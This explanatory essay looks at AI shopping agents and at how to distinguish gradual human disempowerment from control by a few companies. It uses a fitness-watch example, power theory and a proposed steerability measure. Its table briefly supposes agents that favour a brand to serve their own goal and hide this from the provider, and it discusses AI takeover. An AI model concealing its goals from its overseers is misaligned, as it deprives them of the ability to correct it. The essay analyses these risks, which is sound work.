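# Human Disempowerment or Control by a Few AI Companies: How to Tell Them Apart as AI Agents Spend More

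## What changes when an AI agent spends a person's money?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out tasks with little step-by-step direction. An agent can shop, for example, by searching for a product, comparing offers, filling in the checkout form and paying. In 2026, the large AI companies began offering such agents to the public. Meta launched Muse in September, OpenAI launched its always-on agents, called dots, the same month, and Anthropic released a preview of Claude Duet on 21 October, according to The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers*. Meanwhile, card networks and retailers have been working out the terms on which they will accept payments from agents.

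When an agent chooses the product, its user decides less, and people disagree about who, if anyone, gains the influence the user loses. It may go to the companies whose models and shops shape what agents choose. That would be a concentration of control, meaning a transfer of influence from many people to a few people or human-run organisations. If nobody gains it, the result could be human disempowerment, a loss of influence over important outcomes by humanity as a whole, including the people who run AI companies. It is also possible that users lose no important influence, because they still set the goals and agents only do the legwork.

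Here, influence means affecting an outcome, whether intentionally or not. Control means being able to set a goal, reliably achieve it, and change it later. A drought, for example, influences the price of wheat but does not control it.

### One fitness watch

Suppose a runner in Ohio asks her dot to find and buy a fitness watch for under $200. She can do this because she pays for ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, a payment tool for its agents, on 13 November and opened it first to Pro subscribers in the United States (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026).

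Her request specifies the type of product and a maximum price, but not the battery life, the brand, the shop, whether the watch needs a paid subscription, or who receives her heart-rate data. The agent has to settle all of these, and its default on each point is what it does when the user has given no instruction about it. If she had used a shop's website herself, she would probably have come across some of these questions and might have found that she cared about the answers.

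Many of the defaults come from the provider, the company that makes and runs the model or the agent service, which in this case is OpenAI. Under a partnership that OpenAI and the card network Visa announced in June, OpenAI would enable agents to browse, evaluate options and make purchases, while Visa would handle authorisation and watch for fraud (Quartz, 2026). Evaluating options includes choosing one watch over forty others. eWeek's *You Can Now Pay for Stuff in ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI described the product results in Instant Checkout, an earlier and unsuccessful shopping feature, as "organic and unsponsored", a promise that only a company that sets the ranking can make.

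OpenAI has less commercial interest in which watch is bought than it could have. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* that the company charged merchants a small fee on Instant Checkout sales but currently takes no cut of Wallet purchases, though that could change.

The seller still controls the price, delivery, returns and customer service, and it supplies much of the information the agent uses to choose. OpenAI advises businesses to claim their ChatGPT listing and upload feeds of current prices and stock, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments*. Some sellers also adapt their information to agents, so the maker of the runner's watch may have written its description for her agent rather than for her. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026) reports that in a Gartner survey of senior marketing leaders, 39%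 had tailored product information, pricing or offers to the way machines and agents decide.

The platform is the shop, marketplace, operating system or payment network through which an agent must act. A large retailer is often both seller and platform. Walmart, for example, sets the price of the watch and the terms on which an agent may enter the store. Amazon bars outside agents, so the dot can't buy a watch that only Amazon stocks, however good it is. Other shops may shut agents out by accident because their websites treat automated visitors as a threat.

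Once the dot has chosen a watch, it shows the runner the merchant, the item, the total and the card it will charge. She approves with a face or fingerprint scan, which leaves a record of what she allowed. The payment network then issues a token, a stand-in for her card with its own number, security code and expiry date, so that neither the agent nor the shop sees her real card details. Under Visa's June plan, the network also ties each token to one agent and identifies that agent, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay*. Her bank and the network can still refuse the payment, and their fraud systems sometimes flag legitimate agent purchases. Even a successful approval does not guarantee an order, so OpenAI tells customers to check for the shop's confirmation, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet, allowing AI agents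 to shop and pay*.

Five parties took part in the purchase: the runner, OpenAI, the seller, the shop as platform, and the payment network. The runner had a large role at the start and end, and a small one in between. She could approve or reject one watch with her thumbprint, but that step didn't show her the watches the agent had passed over. She could have asked about them, as a careful shopper would. Her card still protects her in eligible disputes, such as one over a defective item, but presumably not if the watch works and just doesn't suit her.

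Purchases like hers are agent-directed spending: an AI agent selects the product or the seller, whether or not a person approves the payment.

### What agents may do in late 2026

AI agents that shop for consumers usually need a person's approval before each payment. ChatGPT Wallet requires it. Claude Duet buys with its user's approval, and buyers in shops that run on Shopify's software must confirm the total on the page before an agent's order goes through, according to the blog AI Central. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Visa expects most agent transactions to work this way at first, with the agent sending its user a notification to approve.

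Walmart has announced a looser system called Agent Profiles, which it said on 21 October would launch within a month. It lets customers register each AI assistant separately in their Walmart account. By default, the customer must approve every purchase. According to the Polish trade outlet Medianews, the customer can instead let the agent buy alone up to a cap, for which Walmart gave $50, $100 and $200 as examples. Medianews also reported that Walmart reserved the right to ask for further approval even below the cap. With a $200 cap, the runner's agent could buy her watch before she had seen it.

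She could also delete the agent's profile at any time, but that is only part of exit, a user's practical ability to switch to another agent or decide without one. She would also need a second agent that the shop allows, or the patience to compare fitness watches herself.

OpenAI is moving in the same direction as Walmart. It expects users eventually to hand over purchases entirely, within limits on the amount, category or time period, but the November launch included none of those controls. Businesses may hand over purchases sooner. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) reports that OpenAI's coding agents could in time buy extra computing and software services on their own, within limits that users set, and Mastercard has described a coffee shop that authorises an agent to buy advertising for a launch. Computing purchases are frequent, small and technical, so few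 engineers would probably want to approve each one by thumbprint.

Survey answers about letting an agent buy unsupervised depend a good deal on the question. Okta, which sells identity and access software, found in its 2026 survey that 31% of consumers were very or rather likely to let an agent complete a purchase without reviewing it first, while 67% were unlikely to, including 41% who ruled it out. Among early adopters of technology, 62% were likely to. Okta also found that willingness to delegate passed 50% for most uses once people could approve or undo the action, according to Help Net Security's *Most consumers aren’t ready to let AI agents shop unsupervised* (2026).

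Biometric Update's *Consumer trust in autonomous agents sinks following security incidents* reports that only 3% of respondents to a survey by a rival firm, Ping Identity, were comfortable with AI handling routine transactions without their final approval. The two firms probably asked different questions, which may explain the gap between 31% and 3%. Ping's shares for low-stakes support (56%), recommendations (29%), action with approval (5%) and routine transactions without it (3%) add up to 93%, which suggests that people picked the one level that suited them best. In the same survey, 42% would let an agent spend at most $100, and 22% would allow no financial transactions at all.

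These are all stated intentions. Both firms also have some interest in a worried public, because they sell tools for checking what an agent may do. The share of Walmart customers who change the default once the profiles are running would be better evidence than either survey.

Agent-directed spending is even harder to estimate in dollars, because the better-documented figures measure related behavior. Adobe found that in September 2026, visitors who reached US retail sites from AI tools were 90% more likely to buy than other visitors, whereas in August 2025 they had been 9% less likely. Bain & Company found that 24% of US online shoppers planned to start their holiday shopping on an AI platform, up from 17% a year before. Both figures include people who ask a chatbot about watches, click through to a shop and choose one themselves, so neither can substitute for a total of agent-directed spending.

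### Two measures and the same watch

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could gradually lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them in each. To detect this loss in the economy, they suggest tracking, among other things, the scale of unsupervised AI spending and the fraction of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI systems.

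They name these measures in a single sentence without saying how to count them. On the natural reading, unsupervised spending covers only purchases that no person approves, so it is narrower than agent-directed spending. It would exclude the watch that the runner approved by thumbprint but include the same watch if the agent bought it under a Walmart spending cap.

A few years later, the runner has told her agent to replace her watch whenever it breaks, for up to $200. When it breaks, the agent buys a $180 model from a brand she has never heard of. A million other users have given the same instruction and get the same watch, which raises unsupervised AI spending by $180 million.

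One possible explanation for that number is that staff at the provider decided to favour the brand, perhaps because its maker had signed a commercial deal. In that case, the choice of watch has passed from a million runners to a handful of people at one company. Those people have control in the full sense because they set a goal, reached it, and can change it, for example by favouring a different brand next month.

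But the same $180 million could have been spent without anyone choosing the brand. In this scenario, the model favored the brand after training. Makers of other watches noticed what agents seemed to favor and had their own AI systems rewrite their product descriptions to match, and the next model learned from those descriptions. Staff at the provider noticed the preference and tried to remove it, but it kept coming back. Steerability is how far agents' choices move toward a target when a given party deliberately sets that target. Here it is low for every human party, including the provider, so the runners have lost influence over what they wear without any company gaining it.

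In a harmless version of this case, unsupervised spending also rises by $180 million, but the runners gave their agents detailed instructions about battery life and data, the agents followed them, and the little-known brand happened to fit best. Anyone who disliked the result could change the instructions or the agent.

The corporate measure behaves the same way. Say a sporting-goods chain lets an AI system decide which watches to stock for the coming year, an order worth tens of millions of dollars. That adds one to the count of major decisions that AI systems primarily make. It adds one if the system's provider has tuned it to prefer certain suppliers, and it adds one if the system follows a pattern that nobody set and nobody can correct. (Deciding what "primarily" means when a manager signs off a recommendation in thirty seconds is a further difficulty.)

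Both measures detect that the buyer or manager is absent when a decision is made. They do not show who, if anyone, can set the criteria beforehand or change them afterwards, which is where the two outcomes differ. Kulveit and colleagues observe that the existing debate often concerns AI concentrating power in a small group of humans, and they ask readers to consider as well that much of that power might effectively pass to AI systems. Their measures would help to show that most people's say over spending was shrinking, but not whether control was passing to a few people or to AI systems.

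A low figure for unsupervised spending would not be very reassuring either. If the runner approves every purchase but only ever sees the one watch her agent has picked, unsupervised spending stays at zero even though she no longer chooses the watch. The figure also doesn't show whether anyone at the provider could make the agent pick a different one.

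## Who is said to gain the control that people give up?

People disagree about who does the choosing once a million runners stop comparing watches for themselves. One view is that no human does. Researchers at the Open Markets Institute, an American anti-monopoly group, expect the choosing to be done by the handful of companies that run the agents. A more optimistic view is that the runners will still choose, with better help than they had before.

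### No human gains it

Kulveit and colleagues use the example of a cup of coffee. A person in a rich country can reliably buy one because a long chain of farmers, scientists, hauliers and baristas, most of them acting in their own interest, supplies it. They serve her because she can pay, and she can pay mainly because other people find her work useful. In the United States, consumer spending is around 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP is paid to workers. Human wants and abilities therefore drive most of what the economy produces.

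Kulveit and colleagues make a similar claim about culture and the state. They consider all three systems fairly well aligned with people, meaning that the systems broadly produce what people want. People maintain this alignment partly on purpose, by voting, striking, boycotting or choosing what to buy. But much of it comes from the systems' dependence on human labour and thought. A government that depends on workers' taxes has a reason to educate them, and even a dictator needs soldiers, who can refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence may do more than elections to keep states aligned with people. They think people overlook it because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

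AI could remove the dependence. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people the rest. A calculator did the arithmetic, but somebody still had to decide what to calculate. AI systems may come to do both, and firms would have several reasons to let them. A firm can copy an AI system, whereas an expert takes years to train. Firms that employ people face minimum wages, safety rules and social security contributions, but few equivalents apply to AI systems. Workers who expect to lose their jobs to machines also have less reason to learn those jobs, which makes the machines more necessary. Above all, a firm that insists on human review of every decision may lose to a rival that doesn't.

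People who lose their wages have less to spend, so sellers have less reason to please them. Separately, AI systems take over decisions about how to spend money. Kulveit and colleagues mention firms' choices of staff, investments and suppliers, and, for consumers, product recommendation, as with the runner's watch. She still has her job and her $200, but she has handed over the comparison between watches, from which watchmakers used to learn something about what people like her wanted.

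As human wants play a smaller part in the three systems, the systems can drift away from serving people. Markets already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did. The three systems may not correct one another. Suppose the state taxes AI profits to replace people's lost wages. The payments keep people fed, but people now depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes, so it has less reason to listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues cite states that live on oil revenue as a precedent.

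People could give up control without anyone planning it, even if every AI system involved does what its user asked. For example, a manager might automate purchasing to keep up with a rival, and a shopper might do it to save time.

The result could be more or less severe. Kulveit and colleagues use the term relative disempowerment for a case where people stay well off through investments, redistribution or a basic income, but direct a shrinking share of what the economy does. Growth looks excellent, but more and more of the activity serves purposes that have little to do with people. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks rich by the usual measures. AI systems might outcompete them for land and energy, and markets might stop maintaining the supply chains that human survival depends on. The million identical watches would be a very mild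 case of relative disempowerment, if they are a case at all, because every runner still has a working watch and $20 left from her budget.

Owners are the hard part of the argument because if firms stop paying wages, somebody presumably collects the savings. Kulveit and colleagues note that the debate dwells on power passing to a small group of humans, but they give reasons to doubt that such a group would stay in charge. AI labour may be too fast, large and complex for anyone to oversee, and some AI systems may in effect come to own themselves. They also cite Millidge's argument that owning capital does not preserve power through rapid technological change. The English landed aristocracy, for example, entered the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs.

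But the entrepreneurs were people too, so the example of a particular elite losing power doesn't show that every human elite will.

### A few companies gain it

Sally Hubbard's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* (Open Markets Institute, June 2026) uses "agent" in its legal sense of someone who acts for another. An estate agent owes duties to a client, but a shopping agent has an owner as well as a user, and the owner may profit from steering the user. Hubbard gives the example of an agent buying an airline ticket. It may find the best fare, or it may charge the traveller more and take a cut, and the traveller can't easily tell which. The agent may even have more information than the airline about how much the traveller is willing to pay.

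Hubbard keeps this problem separate from AI alignment, which concerns whether an AI system does what humans intend. That seems right, since an agent could do exactly what its owner intends and still serve its user badly. *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) calls developers, platforms and advertisers "shadow principals" when an agent reflects their aims as well as its user's. According to Stanford HAI's policy brief *Designing Loyalty* (2026), no rule currently requires companies to disclose such conflicts of interest, so the user may never find out.

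A disloyal agent would do limited harm if its users could easily leave. The Open Markets Institute's *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway*, published in November, warns that agents could concentrate market and political power in a few companies. Its co-author Max von Thun (2026), in *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger*, explains why leaving may become difficult. AI models are increasingly interchangeable, so their makers need another way to keep customers. An agent that knows a user's preferences, has partnerships with her favourite brands and works through her bank, calendar and email is much harder to give up than a chatbot.

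A company's hold on its users can also strengthen with use. *Protocols and Power* (Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) describes a "context flywheel". Each conversation or uploaded file improves an AI application's results, better results attract more users, and more users supply more data. If the data stays with one company, a runner who switches to another company's agent loses the information her old agent had about her knees.

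Some companies also have a head start in reaching users. Google bundles its agent with Search and Android, Meta with WhatsApp and Instagram, and Microsoft with Office. *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* (Colville, 2026), which draws on the same report, lists 29 Google products and 18 Microsoft products that tie in with the company's assistant. A start-up has no comparable set of products, even if its agent is better. For reasons like these, *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) predicts that the first successful agents will mostly belong to companies that are platforms or hope to become platforms, and will follow those companies' business logic.

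Different kinds of companies could gain this power, though. Bostoen and Krämer, in *Is the DMA Ready for Agentic AI?*, distinguish two risks to competition. The owner of an operating system might shut out rival agents, such as OpenAI's, in favour of its own. Alternatively, an agent, which could also be OpenAI's, might become so popular that it acts as a gatekeeper and steers demand.

Once a company has become the gateway, it can charge sellers commissions, impose terms on them and collect their commercial data. It can also favour its partners, and users would have trouble noticing. FitzGerald (2026), in *OpenClaw Shows AI Agents Don't Need to Be Vertically Integrated*, compares agents with search engines. Google was fined €2.4 billion for ranking rival shopping services below its own. Its users could at least see a page of alternatives, whereas an agent often presents a single recommendation.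 Colville extends the worry to politics, because a company that controls people's access to essential services could threaten to withhold them.

Von Thun concedes that the market for agents is still competitive and that many of these harms are only beginning to appear. He expects worse because of what happened in search, social media and online retail, and because bundling is already under way. Colville accepts that the risks are lower where users can easily change agents. Their prediction therefore depends on changing agents becoming difficult, which may or may not happen. Bruegel (2026), a Brussels think tank, says that whether one firm dominates or the market stays open depends on regulatory choices that governments are making now.

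Even a dominant shopping agent might be no more than a bad monopoly, of which there have been many. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, try to say when such power becomes something worse. Borrowing from Max Weber, they define power as an actor's ability to secure outcomes it favours, including over the resistance of others. Their definition of extreme concentration has three components:

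1. AI enables a single actor or a small group to acquire power.
2. The actor uses that power to severely disempower a majority of people.
3. The disempowerment becomes structurally entrenched, so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

The provider's staff who favour one brand of watch have gained a little power through AI, but choosing a million people's watches does not severely disempower anyone, and their power isn't entrenched while users can still change agents. The company would come much closer to the definition if governments and whole industries depended on its AI services and it used that dependence to dictate terms and resist regulation. Stead and Hobbs allow that a developer could still gain a dominant position after making its AI widely available, if it captured almost all of the economic benefit.

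They list "human redundancy" among the routes to entrenchment, and their reasoning here overlaps with that of Kulveit and colleagues. People have kept a stake in governments and companies because those in charge needed them as workers, customers or soldiers. A leader with loyal AI systems could manage without them. The online essay *Extreme power concentration* argues similarly, in economic terms, that if AI lets capital substitute for labour, control shifts toward the owners of capital, who are far fewer than workers.

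The essay assumes that AI systems more or less do what their operators want, which its author admits is "a tall ask". Kulveit and colleagues think that even if each system followed its instructions, the economy as a whole could drift away from what anyone wanted. They therefore disagree with the essay about whether a few people who can direct their own AI systems can also direct the outcome.

Both groups use the word "disempowerment", which makes this disagreement easy to miss. Stead and Hobbs use it to mean that the majority loses power and a minority has it. For Kulveit and colleagues, the loss can extend to all of humanity, in which case the chief executive has no more say than the runner.

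### Users keep it

Even when a market has only a few companies, many people may share control over what happens there. Matthew Barnett's Effective Altruism Forum post *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"* (2024) separates three things that people tend to conflate: developing the most advanced models, providing AI services, and controlling those services, meaning having the power to direct AI systems and determine what tasks they perform. Each can vary without the others. For example, a few developers might license their models to hundreds of providers, or a single provider might let its users do as they like.

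OpenAI develops the model behind the runner's dot and runs the service, but it did not decide that she should buy a fitness watch that day. Another customer may have used his dot in the same hour to book a dentist appointment. In October 2024, Barnett judged that AI development was becoming concentrated, that there was moderately strong evidence that services were too, and that control still looked diffuse.

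A reader objected that the three form a chain, because whoever owns the models and hardware can cut everyone else off. Users would then control AI only as long as the owners let them. Barnett replied by comparing AI to a rented server. Amazon hosts the machine and has the final say in a dispute, but it depends on its customers' money, so in practice the customers decide what runs on the machine. Contracts and law could strengthen users' position, as they do for bank customers. He accepted that people might believe control was dispersed when only a few people held it, but he thought that would be a factual mistake, not a flaw in the distinction.

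The server comparison is a good answer to the worry about being cut off, but it works less well for shopping. A rented server runs the software its customer installs, whereas the dot has to decide everything the runner didn't specify. She certainly determined the task, which is the test in Barnett's definition, but someone or something else may have determined most of the choice. His judgement also dates from two years before OpenAI gave its agents a wallet.

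Agents might even leave buyers with more control than they have ever had. Sellers profit when customers run out of patience comparing products, miss a subscription fee in the small print or forget to cancel it. An agent can compare forty products, read the terms and cancel on time. Goodman (2026) writes in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* that truly independent agents may provide a "computational counterweight" to the platforms. They could find people the best deals and get them past dark patterns, which are design tricks that push website visitors into choices they would not otherwise make.

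The Straits Times opinion piece *How your AI agent may level the playing field against companies* goes further and describes a future in which agents haggle for their users. It presents the coming decade as a contest between households and firms over who keeps the savings. Meta's Muse, which it describes as able to negotiate deals and make phone calls, is free, so this kind of bargaining would not be limited to the rich.

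Research on the economics of agents is more cautious. Stocker and Lehr consider how deals between agents could redistribute bargaining power and weaken businesses that depend on people's attention, presumably because adverts are worth less when software sees them instead of people. They don't treat this as a simple gain for buyers, since the shadow principals remain. The chapter *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) concludes that the outcome is "a design choice".

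Existing software gives the optimists better-documented support. FitzGerald describes OpenClaw, an open-source agent by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger, which can run on models from different companies. Part of it sits on the user's device, where it stores her preferences and manages her connections to email and calendar. When she gives it a task, it passes the relevant information to the model she has picked. She can change models with a one-line command, and the new model has access to the same memory. Several Chinese companies have launched similar products, and Nvidia has built one on OpenClaw's framework.

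Von Thun expects users to stay because their agent knows them, but OpenClaw weakens this important part of his argument by showing that users can keep that knowledge themselves. Moure and colleagues see a similar role for open protocols, shared rules that let different services exchange a user's data. Fideres' *The AI boom is following a familiar script* suggests that AI could also make it easier for business customers to leave, if models become good at converting one company's workflows into another's.

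It is less clear whether many people will have such agents. FitzGerald observes that the leading AI firms are not building theirs this way, and ordinary shoppers are probably more likely to use whatever agent came with their phones. Goodman cautions that some conditions for trustworthy agents, such as enforceable legal duties to the consumer, are not yet in place. A user who can swap models can leave one company, but that helps her only if the next model would choose differently.

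### Humans or AIs, many or few

Barnett's scale from dispersed to concentrated control measures how many hold control, whether they are people or AIs. Dispersed control could mean billions of users directing AI systems, or billions of AI agents each pursuing their own objectives, in which case users would not have kept control. Concentrated control could mean a president who commands every major AI system, or a single AI formed by merging all the others.

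Rose Hadshar, who has written on how AI might concentrate power, asks whether humans or AIs end up with concentrated power, and whether they get it by seeking it or by drift. The two questions form a two-by-two grid, filled in here using the example of the runners' watches.

| | Humans end up with the power | AIs end up with the power |
|---|---|---|
| **By design** | Staff at the provider make the agent favour a brand whose maker pays the company. | Agents favour the brand to serve a goal of their own, and conceal this from the provider. |
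| **By drift** | Users leave the defaults alone and rival agents close, until the provider is choosing a million people's watches without having planned to. | Training and sellers' product descriptions produce a preference that nobody intended and nobody can remove. |

Kulveit and colleagues' argument fits mainly in the "AIs and drift" category, where AI systems influence what people wear without necessarily controlling it.

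The monopoly that the Open Markets Institute describes might start with people drifting into it and become deliberate once the company noticed what it could charge. Hadshar expects most real cases to mix design with drift, and she sees human and AI power as a spectrum too. She finds it more useful to ask whether anyone sought power than whether the change was sudden or gradual. A deliberate power grab could take years, and drift could be quick if, for example, very persuasive AI spread before people had learned to resist it.

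She doesn't think it obvious that concentrated human power would be better than concentrated AI power. Being able to argue with people at a company is little comfort if they have no reason to listen, though many readers will probably feel that it makes human power better.

Hadshar cautions that her own grid assumes power ends up concentrated. A hostile AI takeover or a gradual disempowerment could leave most power with a few actors, which she calls power concentration. But either could also leave it spread among very many actors, none of them human, which she calls a power shift. She doesn't claim to know which is more likely.

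Suppose one company runs every shopping agent in the country, but each runner can see how her agent ranks watches and often changes the ranking. The market for agents is then fully concentrated, but control over the choice of watch is still spread among a million people. The company hasn't taken that control away from them, though it might one day, as Barnett's critic would point out.

Suppose instead that thousands of small firms offer agents, which run on dozens of models and buy from hundreds of brands. The agents react to one another's purchases and to product descriptions that other AI systems wrote, and no firm can change the overall pattern of purchases by adjusting its own agent. A competition authority would see little wrong with this market, since no provider has a large share and switching agents takes a minute. A runner who dislikes the watches on offer can switch to any agent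 she wants, but that won't change what watchmakers produce.

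## Which observations would separate the rival accounts?

Market share doesn't show who controls the agents' purchases in either of these markets, so it would mislead an observer. Control is a demanding standard, so it helps to know what a party needs to meet it before asking what an observer would see.

### What a party needs to be in control

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) observes that long discussions of losing control of AI often don't define control. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, excluding any goal that is a foregone conclusion. By this definition, a provider that wants its agents to buy popular watches has shown no control if the agents would have bought them anyway. A brand whose sales jump after one model update may have been lucky, so the jump alone doesn't show that the brand can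 reliably raise its sales.

Chin and colleagues use "system" to mean whatever someone uses to achieve a goal. The runner's system includes her dot, her card and the shop. But the dot is also part of the system OpenAI uses to pursue its own goals, such as keeping subscribers. One agent can serve both parties without trouble until their goals conflict.

Chin and colleagues set four conditions for being in control, drawing largely on cybernetics, the study of how machines, organisms and organisations regulate themselves.

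1. The party can set goals, and can reset them when they fail or stop being worth pursuing.
2. Its system has a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting. A thermostat reads the temperature, switches the heating on or off, and reads the temperature again.
3. The system has enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, which cyberneticians call requisite variety. A heater that is too weak for a blizzard lacks it, and so does one whose thermostat takes a reading once a year.
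4. The goals of the system's parts are sufficiently aligned with the overall goal. A delivery company doesn't steer its own trucks, but it needs drivers who intend to arrive on time.

To stop their agents favouring the little-known watch brand, the provider's staff would have to notice the pattern among millions of purchases, work out its cause, change the model and check whether purchases changed. They would need to be able to do the same in every product category where a similar habit might appear. If another team earns bonuses on completed sales, it may bring the habit back because the brand sells well. The staff could fail at any of these points even if no AI system resisted them.

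Chin and colleagues emphasise that people can lose control without AI gaining it. One of their examples is AI-generated fake evidence that swamps the courts. Judges become less able to tell true claims from false ones, but the software that generated the fakes gains no control over verdicts.

Control also depends on the goal. The runner can reliably get a working watch without having any say over its brand, so the claim that she has lost control is incomplete until it names the goal. An optimist and a pessimist could agree on every fact about the purchase and still disagree about whether she was in control, because the optimist might have in mind getting a decent watch for under $200, and the pessimist might mean choosing the brand or deciding how her heart-rate data is used.

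A useful test has to measure how much control each party has and compare it with what that party had before. Some social theorists doubt that anyone controls a system as complex as a market. Chin and colleagues discuss two of them, Watson and Brezovec, who argue that outsiders can disturb such a system but never command it. Chin and colleagues define control more broadly, and reply that what the two recommend instead, such as studying how a system works and shaping its conditions, comes close to it. The doubt would also rule out any loss of control to agents, because if nobody ever controls a market, then nobody controlled what shoppers bought before agents existed.

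### Getting one's way and signing things off

Stead and Hobbs took their test of power, getting one's way over the resistance of others, from Weber's *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (1922). By this test, when an agent buys what both the provider and the user wanted, the purchase is weak evidence of the provider's power. Purchases are informative when the two want different things, as when the runner asks for a watch without a subscription but the provider would earn a commission on one with a subscription.

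Weber distinguished power from authority, in which people obey orders because they are orders. A monopolist that can dictate terms to its trading partners has power over them, but Weber did not count that alone as authority. An AI provider could likewise have great power over watchmakers without being able to give them orders. Its relation to its own agents should be much closer to command, so it would be more serious if they kept favouring a brand after staff had told them to stop. Weber added that rulers often formally appear as the servants or agents of the people they rule, and that this does not disprove their authority. The name "agent" is therefore little evidence of whom a product serves.

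The runner's approval of each purchase may also be weak evidence. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model, a principal hires an agent to look into possible projects. The principal has probability *E* of learning what the projects are worth, and the agent has probability *e*. An informed principal picks the project she likes best. If only the agent is informed, she accepts his proposal, because she might do worse by choosing without that information. The agent therefore has real authority with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*, although the principal could overrule him every time.

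Suppose, for illustration, that the runner studies the products herself for one purchase in ten, and that her dot is well informed 95% of the time. She has formal authority over every purchase, but the dot has real authority over 0.9 × 0.95, or about 86% of them. In the model, accepting proposals unread is sensible as long as the two parties' interests overlap enough. So a high approval rate is compatible both with an agent that serves her well and with one that has learned how far it can depart from her interests before she objects. Aghion and Tirole find that overload and urgency both increase the subordinate's real authority, which suggests that thirty approval requests a day would leave her with less control than three.

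The same thing can happen inside the provider. Aghion and Tirole describe shareholders who have limited control over the board, top executives who may dominate it, and divisions whose projects those executives often rubber-stamp. An AI company could add automated checks as another layer. Its executives might approve a new shopping model because engineers recommend it, and the engineers might recommend it because the checks found nothing wrong. The executives clearly have the right to decide, but they may not know which watches the model will favour. An outsider who looked only at the company's organisation chart would conclude that a few people were in control.

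### Influence without control

Suppose 40% of the watches bought by agents running on one provider's model come from a little-known brand, compared with 10% for agents on other models. Nobody at the provider intended this. The brand's maker hires more staff and a rival closes a factory. The model has influenced the market, but the provider controls the result only if its staff can change it.

Sales of the watch could be the same however much control the staff have over the habit. They have control if they know about the habit, could remove it and choose to leave it alone. They don't if they try to remove it and fail. Staff who could remove it but have never noticed it are in between, and one good audit might give them control.

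Observers could easily get this wrong by inferring goals from behaviour. Chin and colleagues allow such inferences because many goals are never written down. For example, nobody set mathematics the goal of discovering mathematical truths, but one can reasonably attribute that goal to the field by watching what mathematicians do. An observer who reasoned the same way about the 40% would wrongly conclude that the provider had a goal of promoting the brand. Avoiding this mistake requires seeing what happens when the provider's goal changes.

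The political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), imagined standing on a street corner and commanding all the drivers to keep to the right. They obey, but only because they were going to do it anyway. A policeman who sends the traffic down a side street does have power over the drivers. Dahl measured the difference by subtraction:

*M* = (probability of the response if A acts) − (probability of the response if A does not act)

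He gave the example of a student with a 1% chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. Politely mentioning the book doesn't change that chance, so *M* is 0. Threatening to fail him raises it to 99%, so *M* is 0.98. *M* can also be negative, as when a father asks his son to mow the lawn and the son reliably goes swimming instead.

Dahl used "power", "influence" and "control" interchangeably for this purpose, and he noted that his measure does not depend on what A intends. It would therefore count an unintended habit as well as a policy. For control, the act in the formula has to be A deliberately setting a goal.

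### Steerability in three invented worlds

Steerability is Dahl's subtraction with that restriction. It is the share of purchases that go to a target product when a party sets that target, minus the share that go to it when the party does not. A score of 1 means the party can move every purchase to the target, 0 means its efforts make no difference, and a negative score means they reduce the target's share.

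In an invented example, agents in each of three worlds buy 1,000 fitness watches, and every watch costs $180. A researcher runs the same 1,000 purchases three times. In the first run, nobody sets a target. In the second, the users ask for features that only one watch has. In the third, the users give their usual instructions and the provider tries to steer the agents toward that watch.

| World | Target bought when nobody sets it | When users set it | When the provider sets it | User steerability | Provider steerability |
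|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users keep control | 50 | 950 | 100 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| The provider gains control | 50 | 350 | 650 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Nobody holds control | 50 | 350 | 100 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

Agents spend $180,000 in every run in every world, so spending can't tell the worlds apart.

A researcher who could give instructions only as a user would do a little better. She would find 0.90 in the world where users keep control and 0.30 in the other two, so she could say with confidence whether something had weakened users' control over their purchases. But she couldn't tell whether the provider had taken control or had lost it too, because she would find 0.30 in both cases. Only the run in which the provider sets the target separates these two worlds, with 650 purchases in one and 100 in the other.

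Random variation is unlikely to hide this gap, because with 1,000 independent purchases per run, each steerability score has a margin of error of about 0.02 or 0.03. Real purchases are less independent, since agents running on the same model tend to make similar choices, so a real study would need requests that are varied as well as numerous.

User and provider steerability don't have to add up to a fixed total. In the world where nobody holds control, users score 0.60 lower than in the world where they keep it, but the provider scores no higher. Both scores could also be high. A company that hosts the model and runs the checkout can presumably write a rule that overrides the model's choice, so it could change most purchases even if users could too. For the provider to score only 0.05 while users score 0.90, something would have to prevent it from overriding the agent, such as users running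 the agent on their own machines. Where both score 0.90, users have control for as long as the provider lets them, which is what Barnett's critic feared.

Weber's definition suggests another run for that case, in which users and the provider set different targets at the same time. If most purchases still follow the users' targets, the users keep control even when the provider opposes them. If most follow the provider's targets, the users' 0.90 depended on the provider not opposing them.

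A single high score also isn't enough to show control, because a party in control can change its goal. A company that can start a craze for a brand but can't end it has a lot of influence but little control. To show control, the provider would have to move purchases to a second watch the following month, and then back to the original pattern.

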